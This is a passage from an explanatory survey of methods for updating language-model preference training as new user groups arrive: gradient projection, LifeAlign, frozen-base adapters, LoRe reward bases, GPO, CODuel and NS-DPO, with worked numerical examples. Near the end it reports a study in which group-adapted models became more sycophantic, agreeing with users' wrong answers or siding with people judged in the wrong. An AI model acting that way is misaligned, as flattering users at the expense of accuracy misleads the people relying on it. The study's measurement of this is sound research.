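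The image model trained this way on 191,466 new comparisons, with 285,000 old ones as the reference. Its accuracy on the old test fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. On the new tests, it rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetic quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for how well an image follows its prompt. But the paper's comparison of design choices doesn't include ordinary training on the new data, so it's unclear how much of the retention comes from projection. The finished model reached 86.7% on the old test through a second stage with extra inputs and unlabelled images.

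Projection also needs old comparisons at every step, and a team that still has all 285,000 comparisons could instead retrain the model on them jointly. The second pass through the network at each step roughly doubles the computation if the batches are the same size, although the paper calls the overhead negligible.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients in their two-stage runs were already nearly at right angles, and projection may do little in such cases. At a cosine of −0.007, it changes a step by less than 1% of its length. It could still help if tiny conflicts add up over hundreds of steps, but only with an accurate reference gradient. Suppose the gradient from a small batch has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient of all the old data, and the rest is unrelated noise. Projection then removes only about $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the harm. In addition, if a model fits its old data well,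 its gradient on that data is close to zero. A long move can still raise the old loss, but the old gradient gives projection little information about which directions to avoid until some of that harm has happened.

### LifeAlign's loss and its replay store

*LifeAlign* applies projection once per stage, to the whole update, and combines it with replay and a modified DPO loss. With $r$ as the DPO margin between the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

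$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\log\sigma(r)$$

FPO stands for focalised preference optimisation. The squared factor shrinks as the policy becomes more confident in the right answer. The effect on training is clearest from the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a comparison pushes on the margin:

| Margin $r$ | Squared factor | Push under DPO | Push under FPO |
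|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |

FPO therefore gives most weight to comparisons that the policy gets wrong and almost none to those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The paper says the factor stays close to 1 for margins of zero or below, but at zero it is 0.25.

The loss also changes the result when groups disagree. Suppose 20% of the comparisons on one pair are replayed American choices that all favour the secular reply, and the other 80% are Indian choices that all favour the religious one. With $\beta = 1$ and a base model that favours neither, DPO would settle at a probability of 0.20 for the secular reply, which is the Americans' share of the data. FPO would settle at about 0.37 because it gives less weight to the majority's comparisons once the policy fits them, although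 it was not designed to give the minority more influence.

For replay, the method adds a random 20% of each stage's data to a fixed-size store. When the store is full, the method deletes the oldest examples first, so the company's earliest users would be the first to lose the protection replay provides.

### How LifeAlign merges an update

Each stage trains an adapter, and the method removes the smaller parts of the resulting change before merging it into the model. It uses singular value decomposition to break the change matrix into directions, each with a size, and keeps the fewest directions that hold at least 90% of the sum of squared sizes. If the sizes were 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares would be 25, 9, 1 and 0.25. The first two hold 96% of the total, so the other two would be dropped. The assumption is that the large directions carry the new preference and the small ones are mostly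 noise.

The method then flattens the cleaned update into a vector $u$ and compares it with the stored updates from earlier stages. It splits $u$ into $u_\parallel$, the part that some combination of the earlier updates can reproduce, and $u_\perp$, the part at a right angle to all of them. The model receives

$$u_{\text{merged}} = u_\perp + \lambda\,u_\parallel, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

and the merged update joins the store for use in later stages.

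If the only earlier update were $(1, 0)$, a new update of $(-2, 3)$ would become $(-1, 3)$, and $(2, 3)$ would become $(1, 3)$. The method halves the part of the new update that lies along the earlier one, whether the two agree or conflict, whereas the rule for the image model acts only on conflicts. If both groups share a preference, the second update strengthens it only half as much as it otherwise would. This may not be a drawback, since a moving reference otherwise exaggerates shared preferences.

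The overlap may also be very small. After five stages, the earlier updates span at most five directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so an unrelated update would barely overlap with them.

### LifeAlign's results

The main trial trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn. They covered general instructions (Capybara-Preferences), answers by human experts (HC3), the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, safety again (Safe-RLHF), and factual truth (TruthfulQA). Every stage began with imitation training and continued with preference training. A DeepSeek model then scored the replies against reference answers:

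| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| *LifeAlign* | 57.42 | +1.31 |
| Joint training | 57.01 | – |
| Separate model for each task | 54.84 | – |
| Replay | 49.11 | −6.66 |
| O-LoRA | 48.66 | −18.28 |
| EWC | 46.15 | −11.82 |
| CPPO | 46.05 | −10.20 |
| GEM | 45.15 | −10.47 |
| L2P | 34.04 | +3.26 |

Keeping updates apart is not enough by itself, as three of the weaker methods also try to do this. O-LoRA trains each new adapter to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, and it had the largest performance loss in the table. GEM uses stored examples to block steps that would raise the loss on earlier tasks, much like gradient projection, and did worse than replaying examples. L2P leaves the model's weights unchanged and selects from a pool of learned prompts. It lost no performance, but it learned little to begin with.

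When the researchers removed both FPO and the merging procedure, the final average was 49.11. FPO alone raised it to 51.83 and merging alone to 55.63, so merging accounts for most of the gain. They didn't report separate results for the noise filter and the projection, but among the settings they tried, a 90% threshold and $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best. With the tasks in reverse order, backward transfer was +0.51, compared with −3.41 for replay.

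The lead over ordinary replay depends on the base model. It was 8.3 points with Qwen, 3.5 with Llama 3.1 and 0.7 with Mistral. The average does not show that the Qwen model was weak on helpfulness, where it scored 46.54 against 54.01 for joint training. The summary figures also need care, because the paper gives a final average of 39.72 for plain sequential training, but the six task scores it reports average 44.52.

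A model can also match a reference answer without satisfying the people whose comparisons trained it. As with COPR's three tasks, a prompt often shows which dataset it came from, so the trial doesn't test how the method handles groups with conflicting preferences.

### Adding weights to a frozen reward function

A developer can avoid merging by freezing the old model and training only an addition to it. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) tried this on robots that start with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. A person then teaches the robots a style, such as closing a drawer from the right, by comparing pairs of short movement sequences.

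Such datasets often hold only a few hundred comparisons. Retraining the whole reward function on so few can make it fit them so closely that it stops rewarding the original task properly. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. In a simulation of the drawer task, a reward function retrained on 200 comparisons gave high scores only in a narrow range of situations. A robot that follows such a function might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer.

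Their method leaves each layer's weights $\psi_0$ frozen and adds the product of two small matrices. For an input $c$, the layer's output is

$$h = \psi_0 c + \psi_B\psi_A c$$

and only $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ change in training. The matrix $\psi_B$ starts at zero, so the reward function is unchanged at first. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the researchers' rank of 16 means 8,192 trainable weights instead of 65,536, which leaves less room to overfit.

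With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, the added weights retained more of the original skill than full retraining (a return of 3,576 against 2,971) but learned the style less well (−94 against −18, where higher is better). With 400 comparisons, they did better on both the original skill (4,622 against 3,412) and the style (−3.9 against −10.7). The researchers also trained on the old and new comparisons together, their closest test to joint retraining. Across 12 combinations of task and dataset size, the added weights had the better average return on the original task in 11, but on the style in only five. The added weights seem to preserve the old behaviour better than they learn the new one, at least when data are scarce.

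In one test, a real four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side of them. It succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with the added weights, compared with 10% with full retraining. With SURF, a rival method that augments the data, it succeeded in 75% of trials but had near-collisions in 40%, compared with 10% with the added weights. The comparisons behind these results came from hand-written scoring rules rather than real users.

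If the base is frozen, switching the addition off restores the original function exactly, which merging cannot guarantee. With the addition on, the combined function can still perform badly on the original task. The company would have a base reward model for the American raters and an addition for the doctors. The American behaviour would stay intact whenever the system left the addition out.

### One adapter for each client

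In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) extend this to several groups that train at the same time and don't share data. Each client, such as a hospital, has a private adapter on top of a base model that all clients share. For client $i$, an adapted weight matrix is

$$W_i = W + B_iA_i$$

up to a scaling factor. In each round, the server sends out the base. Each client combines it with its own adapter, takes three DPO steps that change both, and returns only the change to the base. The server averages these changes. The hope is that the base learns what clients have in common and the adapters absorb their differences.

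Jiang's earlier analysis of federated DPO found that disagreement between the clients' gradients limits convergence. Jiang and Sarkar prove a bound that counts only the disagreement remaining after the adapters are applied and adds a penalty for adapters that haven't finished training. They show that the remaining disagreement is smaller than the original disagreement only under extra conditions, including that the adapters change the model in similar directions.

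The small trial used DistilGPT-2, a model with about 82 million weights, and five clients with 120 comparisons each. After 80 rounds on a dataset of Reddit comments, accuracy averaged about 80% with private adapters and 82% without them. On HH-RLHF, it averaged about 95% with adapters and 92% without, although the paper's client-by-client results give 90% to 92% with adapters. Disagreement between gradients fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200 on the Reddit data, but the researchers note that ordinary training progress could explain some of this drop.

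These figures provide very little evidence about groups with different preferences. The researchers divided the comparisons among clients at random, so there were no systematic disagreements between clients for the adapters to learn. They also measured performance on the training comparisons, where extra weights can raise accuracy through memorisation.

All the clients also trained together. In the company's case, the American raters might stop sending comparisons while the Indian raters and doctors keep changing the base. The American adapter would then be applied to a base it had never trained with, and its corrections might no longer work. The company could freeze the base after the first stage, but later groups could not improve the shared base.

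### Limiting a change to the requests that support it

Adapters can also be divided by how widely their changes should apply instead of by user group, as in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Its system, SLIFT, learns from what users write after a reply. These messages often mix several kinds of feedback, so SLIFT splits each one into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original request. In the paper's example, "Fix" covers a factual correction and a length limit, which any valid answer must respect. "Spec" covers a request for a kitchen analogy, which favors some valid answers over others. "Null" covers a request for an unrelated poem, which the system doesn't learn from.

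Two adapters share one frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns the Fix parts by imitating what the frozen model would predict if it could see them. At each token, training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^G\,\|\,p^H\big) + \lambda_B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^G\,\|\,p^B\big)$$

where $p^G$ is the Generalist's distribution, $p^H$ is the frozen model's with the Fix parts in view, and $p^B$ is the frozen model's without them. The second term limits side effects. The other adapter, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's reply and outputs either "KEEP" or "APPLY" with a short instruction. After an "APPLY", the Generalist revises its reply once.

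On MemoryBench, a test with simulated feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 49.2 to 51.9 with the Generalist adapter alone and to 55.9 with both adapters. With DPO, the score was 47.8. Another trial used a 14-billion-parameter model, Ministral3, and 15,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. The model's score on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, rose from about 65.9 to 69.7.

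When Li and colleagues trained the Specialist without any "KEEP" examples, it applied changes too widely, and the IFEval score fell to 57.6, about 8 points below the model with no adapters. The full system changed only 13% of the replies on that test and none on a test of academic knowledge. When they sent both Fix and Spec through the Generalist, the IFEval score was 67.6, so mixing the two kinds of change did much less damage than applying refinements indiscriminately.

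SLIFT sorts feedback based on the request and the reply, not on who the user is. If an Indian user answers the secular reply with "you could have mentioned prayer", the feedback would probably count as Spec. When the next person writes about a loss, the Specialist would have to choose whether to suggest prayer with no more information about that person's group than a single policy has. The sorting also depends on which answers the frozen model classifies as valid. If that model treats one group's convention as a requirement, the convention becomes part of everyone's default.

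### Choosing the right part, and keeping the parts together

Any system with separate adapters needs a way to choose between them when a prompt arrives, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit. In the theoretical example, where group A prefers response 1 80% of the time and group B 30%, the best single policy matched 55% of choices and a policy that always knew the group matched 75%. With the wrong adapter, the match falls to 25%. If the system picks the right adapter with probability $a$, the expected match is

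$$0.75a + 0.25(1-a) = 0.25 + 0.5a$$

It therefore has to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than a single policy for everybody. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so it would do worse than the single policy.

Choosing an adapter is easy when a doctor signs in through the hospital's network, because the sign-in already identifies the group. A user's country is also easy to obtain, but it is a poor guide to one person's preferences. Asking users to choose their own adapter respects their judgement, though many won't bother, and some may not want to declare a religion or political leaning. A doctor in India belongs to two of the company's groups, and combining both adapters could produce effects that neither had in training. Marta and colleagues leave combinations of styles to future work.

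A model can also infer the condition from its input. In its second stage, the image reward model learned to estimate from an image how capable the generator was, and adjusted its scores accordingly. It reached 77.8% on the old test with an estimator that was trained in advance and then frozen, and 86.7% with one that learned from scratch along with the scoring. This suggests that a selector should learn from the final task instead of from labels alone, but a prompt may not reveal a user's values the way an image reveals its generator's quality.

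Storage also grows with the number of adapters. The adapter that Bhandari and colleagues used has 84 million weights, or about 168 MB at 16-bit precision. Adapters for ten groups would take less than 2 GB, but adapters for 100,000 individual users would take about 17 TB. Feedback is scarcer than storage. If American and Indian raters both dislike long replies, two fully separate adapters must each learn this from their own group's comparisons, and a later correction to one does not change the other. A shared base can hold such common preferences, but it must keep changing to learn them, which again puts groups that no longer send feedback at risk. Reward bases avoid some of this duplication by giving every group the same few scoring functions and learning only how much weight each group puts on them.

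## Trials of fitting a new group from a few comparisons

A company can avoid affecting earlier groups by not updating the policy for each new one. It learns once how people's preferences vary, freezes that knowledge, and then describes each new group by a few numbers or a few examples of its choices. When the doctors arrive, the company adds a description of them, and the American and Indian descriptions don't change. The order of arrival doesn't matter either, because each description depends only on the frozen knowledge and that group's own comparisons.

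### Fitting a reward basis

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrow this idea from recommender systems, which predict a person's tastes from a few ratings because many people's tastes vary in similar ways. LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling. It assumes that the reward of person $i$ is a weighted sum of $B$ shared scoring functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\,R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{i,b}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{i,b}=1$$

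The functions $R_1,\dots,R_B$ are the reward basis, and $w_i$ holds the person's weights.

In the trials, an existing reward model first turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. Each scoring function is a weighted sum of those numbers, so ten functions have 40,960 adjustable values. Training then fits the functions and the earlier users' weights together:

$$\min_{R,\,\{w_i\}}\ \sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_i} -\log\sigma\Big(w_i^\top\big[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

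This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a separate reward for each person. Dividing by $|D_i|$, the number of comparisons from person $i$, gives everyone the same influence however much feedback they sent. The researchers don't specify what the functions should measure. They choose $B$, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out comparisons.

For a newcomer, LoRe freezes $R$ and minimises the same loss over only the newcomer's weights. With ten functions, each person has ten weights, which take up 20 bytes at 16-bit precision. Storing the weights for 100,000 people would take 2 MB, compared with about 17 TB for separate adapters. Freedman's voting method builds its stored reward models on a basis of this kind.

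In this example with invented numbers, the basis has one function for detail and one for warmth, and the doctors send three comparisons. The middle columns show how much higher the preferred reply scores than the rejected one.

| Comparison | Detail | Warmth | Reward gap after fitting | Predicted chance of the doctors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
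| 3 | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

With weight $w$ on detail and $1-w$ on warmth, the reward gaps in the three comparisons are $3w-1$, $3w-2$ and $2-3w$. The loss is lowest at $w = 0.80$, so the doctors' description is (0.80, 0.20). If the doctors had given the opposite verdict on comparison 1, the weight on detail would have been 0.31. Raters often reverse their own verdicts, so three comparisons are too few to give a reliable description.

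### How few comparisons suffice

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on new users from three datasets. They compared it with a single reward for all users, fitted to the earlier users' comparisons.

| Data | Newcomers | Comparisons from each | Accuracy, single reward (%) | Accuracy, LoRe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
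| Reddit summaries | 20 real annotators | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 643 real participants | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The results for simulated users are the least informative. Each simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The comparisons are also easy, because each one pairs a user's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite.

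With the Reddit annotators, LoRe led by 6.2 points when each earlier user gave 100 comparisons, but by only 2.4 points when each gave 150, as in the table.

The PRISM result is surprisingly good, given that four verdicts can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people. LoRe gained ten points and predicted newcomers as accurately as earlier users, while two other personalised methods did worse on newcomers than the single reward. LoRe's accuracy rose as newcomers supplied more examples, but some of its lead may come from a better average reward. Giving every newcomer the same weights would test this. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which methods that ignore individual differences often matched or beat personalised ones.

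Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of weighted sum but allow negative weights. They also choose which comparisons to request. Let $d$ be the vector of score differences between two replies, $d_s$ the same vector for each pair already judged, and $\hat w$ the current weights. The method looks for the pair with the largest uncertainty:

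$$u(d) = \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \kappa I + \sum_s \sigma'(\hat w^\top d_s)\,d_s d_s^\top$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 at zero. Suppose $\kappa = 1$, the current weights are zero, and one pair has been judged, whose replies differed by 2 in detail and 0 in warmth. Then the diagonal entries of $H$ are 2 for detail and 1 for warmth. A new pair that differs by 1 in detail has an uncertainty of 0.71, and one that differs by 1 in warmth has an uncertainty of 1, so the method selects the warmth pair. In one experiment, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

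*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* also uses a person's past choices to decide what to ask, discarding replies that those choices already rule out. This reduces the number of comparisons, but the method still updates the policy by online DPO after each one, so it doesn't protect what the policy learned from earlier groups.

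Most of Shenfeld and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated people. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a taste for formal or for short replies. Personalised replies beat ordinary ones 77% of the time after 5 answers from the user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. They also used simulated judgements on PRISM, because their method needs several people to judge the same pair and the original participants rarely did. Bose and colleagues trained on the original comparisons, presumably relying on the existing reward model to relate different prompts.

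Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a trial with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to fit the weights, then chose between a default GPT-4o reply and a personalised version on 15 more prompts. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The result is encouraging because the scoring functions came from simulated users. But the trial didn't test a version fitted to the average volunteer, so part of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

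In nearly all of these tests, each newcomer is one person. The company could pool the Indian raters' comparisons and treat the group as one newcomer, but the fitted weights would then reflect the group's average preferences and hide disagreements within it.

### Predicting a group's answers from examples

A second approach keeps examples of a group's choices instead of weights. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a small separate network on opinion surveys. They repeatedly picked a group, showed the network what share of the group chose each answer on a random subset of questions, and trained it to predict the shares on the rest. When a new group arrives, the network uses that group's examples to make predictions without further training.

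The main test used 22 US demographic groups. The researchers trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of them and tested on the rest, using 15 examples with one base language model and 20 with another. On average, the module's predictions matched the unseen groups' answers 7.1% better than the strongest alternative, and training on more groups helped. In a test with 14 countries, the lead was 8.4%.

Each of these examples holds more information than a single comparison because it summarises many respondents' answers. The American test is also easier than it looks because its groups overlap. A survey respondent can count towards both an income group and a religious group, so the answers of an "unseen" religious group may already have influenced training through the income groups. The test on countries is cleaner in this respect. Zhao and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions in English, so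 the results don't show how well the module would predict preferences between long replies.

The module might also fail for a group that differs greatly from those it trained on. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse this problem for a simplified network that reads a newcomer's comparisons and predicts the next choice. The network computes an average,

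$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $d_j$ holds the feature differences between two replies, and $z_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on which reply the person chose. It then converts $\hat\mu$ into estimated weights by multiplying it by a fixed matrix.

The average $\hat\mu$ doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. With a single feature that always differs by 1, it approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$ for a person with weight $\theta$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A network tuned to be right for the first person multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates the second person's weight as 2.1 and predicts a choice rate of 89% instead of 98%. More examples don't correct this error, and with several features it can also change which reply the network predicts.

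Sun and colleagues present this as a fundamental limit of yes-or-no comparisons, but their proof covers only the simplified network. Under the Bradley–Terry model, logistic regression would recover the weights from enough varied comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues use this method to fit their newcomers' weights.

Sun and colleagues correct the distortion by recording how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the reward gap is half the average choice divided by the average response time, so dividing by time removes the distortion. In a simulation with GPT-2, accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of person rose from 69.4% to 87.5% when the model also received response times. For familiar kinds, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

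The team then used records of 42 people choosing between gambles on snacks. Response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from people held out of training, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with only four. Response times may be less useful for chatbot replies, because the time a person takes to read two long answers could hide the time they take to decide.

### Learning a starting point from earlier users

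Before a newcomer arrives, these methods learn how preferences vary. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents a method that starts with no preference data and learns from one user after another. The test case is a tutor with six teaching styles, such as proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers in two styles and records which the student prefers.

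The CODuel method leaves the language model unchanged and describes each student by seven weights. Six are for the styles, and one is for how closely the student follows a separate model's rating of which style suits the question. After each session, CODuel refits a model of how the weights vary across students. It uses that model as the starting estimate of the next student's weights and adjusts the estimate after each choice the student makes.

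The method's score is its regret, the total value lost by showing answers below the student's best option. If the best style is worth 1.0 and the system shows styles worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. The system must show two different styles, so if the second-best style is worth 0.9, 0.1 of this regret is unavoidable and the excess regret is 0.4.

| Method | Eight new student profiles | 350 students with mixed traits | 350 students with added quirks |
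|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Learning each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The table shows how much of the excess regret from random pairs each method removed. Learning from earlier students helped, and helped more as students accumulated. CODuel's excess regret was 14% to 16% lower than with learning from scratch in the first quarter of arrivals, and 27% to 31% lower in the last quarter.

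Data from earlier users can also mislead the system about a new user. On the eight new profiles, two methods that learn a population average removed 23% of the excess regret, less than learning from scratch did. To avoid this, CODuel uses the population model only while it predicts completed students' choices better than learning each student alone. In a simulated population with no shared pattern, removing this check raised excess regret to 13% above that of learning from scratch.

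But the check averages over all completed students. If a small group of Indian students arrived after hundreds of Americans, the population model could keep passing while serving the newcomers badly. Puech and colleagues also assume the population doesn't change, and offer no guarantee if preferences drift. A language model simulated all the students. In 204 comparisons, its choices matched those of two authors 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 70% of the time.

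### Groups that the frozen functions cannot describe

Suppose the company built its basis from American raters, and the basis has only the two functions for detail and warmth. The Indian raters now prefer a religious reply to a secular one that is equally detailed and warm. Each function gives the two replies the same score, so the reward gap is zero whatever the weights. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance of either choice, no matter how many more of these comparisons the company collects.

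LoRe is also limited because its weights can't be negative and must sum to one. A newcomer's reward gap therefore always lies between the smallest and largest gaps among the functions. If every function favours the secular reply, LoRe predicts that every newcomer will too. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, which could reverse a preference but can't represent a quality that none of the functions measures.

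The company could detect the problem by holding back some of the newcomers' comparisons and testing the fitted weights on them. If accuracy stays near 50% however many comparisons the company fits, even though the raters agree with each other, the basis probably lacks a function that the newcomers' preferences depend on. The company could then add a third function, train it on the Indian comparisons with the first two frozen, and give the earlier groups zero weight on it. The earlier groups' rewards would stay the same, but the zero weight would treat the American raters as indifferent when they preferred the secular reply. Recording that preference would require American comparisons about religious replies. Refitting the whole basis would also require old data, and it could change what the earlier groups' stored weights mean.

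The quality of a basis therefore depends on the people who trained it. Kang tries to make this precise for a fixed, finite set of users whose rewards are weighted sums of shared functions. A system learns both the functions and the weights from the users' choices. Its total regret is the reward it loses by not recommending each user's best response, and Kang asks when this total stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs.

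The answer is a condition on the diversity of the users. Let $\lambda_i$ be user $i$'s true weights, and let $g(x,y)$ be the error in a candidate set of functions. Consider every candidate that gets the users' weights almost right but still recommends wrong responses. For all of these, the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,x,y}\big[(\lambda_i\cdot g(x,y))^2\big]$$

must stay above some positive number. In other words, every error that leads to bad recommendations must show up in some users' rewards.

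If all the users weight detail and warmth equally, for example, their choices determine only the sum of the two functions. An error that adds 1 to the detail score and subtracts 1 from the warmth score leaves their rewards unchanged. But it would raise the reward by 0.6 for a doctor who gives detail a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2.

Kang shows that when the condition holds, a simple system that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded regret. The number of stored comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number needed. When the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least logarithmically with time.

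The result assumes that the true rewards belong to the family of models being fitted, that this family is suitably bounded and continuous, and that each user's best response beats all others by some minimum amount. The last assumption is strong for long replies, many of which are about equally good. That assumption also makes the condition easy to meet for the existing users, because an error that changes none of their rewards can't change their best responses. The theorem gives no guarantee for newcomers, such as the doctor in the example, because they are not among the existing users. It suggests that a company should build its basis from people who differ in ways that matter for the replies, since more raters of the same kind would leave the same errors hidden.

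### Turning a fitted reward into different replies

A fitted reward only scores responses, so the company still needs a way to use those scores to change what users receive. The simplest way is to generate several responses and show the one with the highest reward. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in one experiment, and in another they used the reward to steer the model during generation. Neither method changes the policy's weights, so neither affects earlier groups.

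Selection works only if the candidates include a reply the group wants. If the policy writes a religious reply 1% of the time, a set of 16 candidates includes at least one only 15% of the time. A set of 64 includes at least one 47% of the time, but takes 64 times as much computation as generating one reply. In that case, an accurate reward for the Indian raters is of little use with a policy that learned mostly from Americans.

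Bose and colleagues describe another option, which is to train one policy $\pi_b$ for each scoring function. Because LoRe's weights sum to one, the DPO solution for a person with weights $w$ is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_{b=1}^{B}\pi_b(y\mid x)^{w_b}$$

If the odds of one reply over another are 9 to 1 under the detail policy and 1 to 4 under the warmth policy, the doctors' weights give combined odds of $9^{0.8}\times 0.25^{0.2} \approx 4.4$ to 1. New groups then need no new policies, but producing each reply may require running all $B$ existing policies. The researchers measured only how well LoRe predicts choices, not how it affects replies.

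The company could also train the policy further on the fitted reward, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for their module. If all groups share that policy, this brings back the risk of forgetting earlier groups' preferences. Using a separate adapter for each group would avoid that risk.

Even adapting a separate model to each group can have uneven effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* adapted four models to each of 13 demographic groups in three ways: a one-line description of the group in the prompt, imitation training and DPO. The two training methods used between 13,500 and 28,170 preference pairs per group, so they did not test learning from little data. Groups defined by the same attribute, such as income, received equal numbers of pairs.

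DPO brought the models closer to every group's most common survey answers, but it also widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups on all five attributes. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans from the start, and training roughly doubled that gap. They initially matched men better than women, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up higher. Training on the same number of comparisons for each group therefore doesn't ensure that the model will serve them equally well.

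The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. In another, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Other tests used posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and measured how strongly the model sided with them.

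Sycophancy shifted differently for different groups, and the seven measures often moved in opposite directions for the same group, so an overall average hid much of the change. A model could become less accommodating in style while giving in more on substance. DPO achieved a better match than imitation training, with smaller shifts in the harmful directions. The test questions and posts didn't reveal the user's relevant traits, so the shifts were in the trained models' weights. Anyone given a group's model could therefore encounter them, including people outside the group.

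## Simulations of populations whose preferences change

Most of the methods described so far try to preserve what a model learned from earlier feedback, but the model should forget some of it when people change their minds.

Two methods are designed to track such changes. One gives older comparisons less weight, and the other replaces earlier raters with newly recruited ones. Researchers have tested both on simulated populations, where they choose how preferences change and therefore know the true preferences.

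### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to preferences that change over time. Their method is NS-DPO, short for non-stationary DPO. It starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the time step $t$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The developer wants a policy that fits the rewards at the present step $T$, but all the comparisons come from earlier steps. NS-DPO uses them all and multiplies each one's DPO loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

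$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$, $t_i$ is the step at which someone made that comparison, and the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The newest comparisons, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison made 51 steps earlier has about 7% of that weight, since $0.95^{51} \approx 0.073$. If each step is a month, 51 steps is just over four years. A hundred steps of feedback together weigh about as much as 20 steps of new feedback.

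The discount matters most after a sudden change. The following shares are calculated for 100 steps with equal amounts of feedback and $\gamma = 0.95$:

| Preferences change at step | Share of comparisons made after the change | Share of total weight under NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If everyone reverses their preferences at step 81, ordinary DPO follows the old preferences, which make up 80% of the data. NS-DPO follows the new ones, but only by 65 to 35.

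NS-DPO trains once on the whole set of timestamped comparisons and gives older ones less weight, so it is a weighted form of joint retraining. This discounting doesn't help a company that has deleted its old comparisons.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the trained policy $\hat\pi$ can do. They measure its regret against the best policy for the present, $\pi_T^*$:

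$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T^*}\,r(x,y,T) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\,r(x,y,T)\Big]$$

The proof covers a simple kind of policy, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. It makes five assumptions:

- The features and weights are bounded.
- Only one set of weights gives the best policy at each step.
- The best weights move by no more than a known total, $B_T$, over the whole period.
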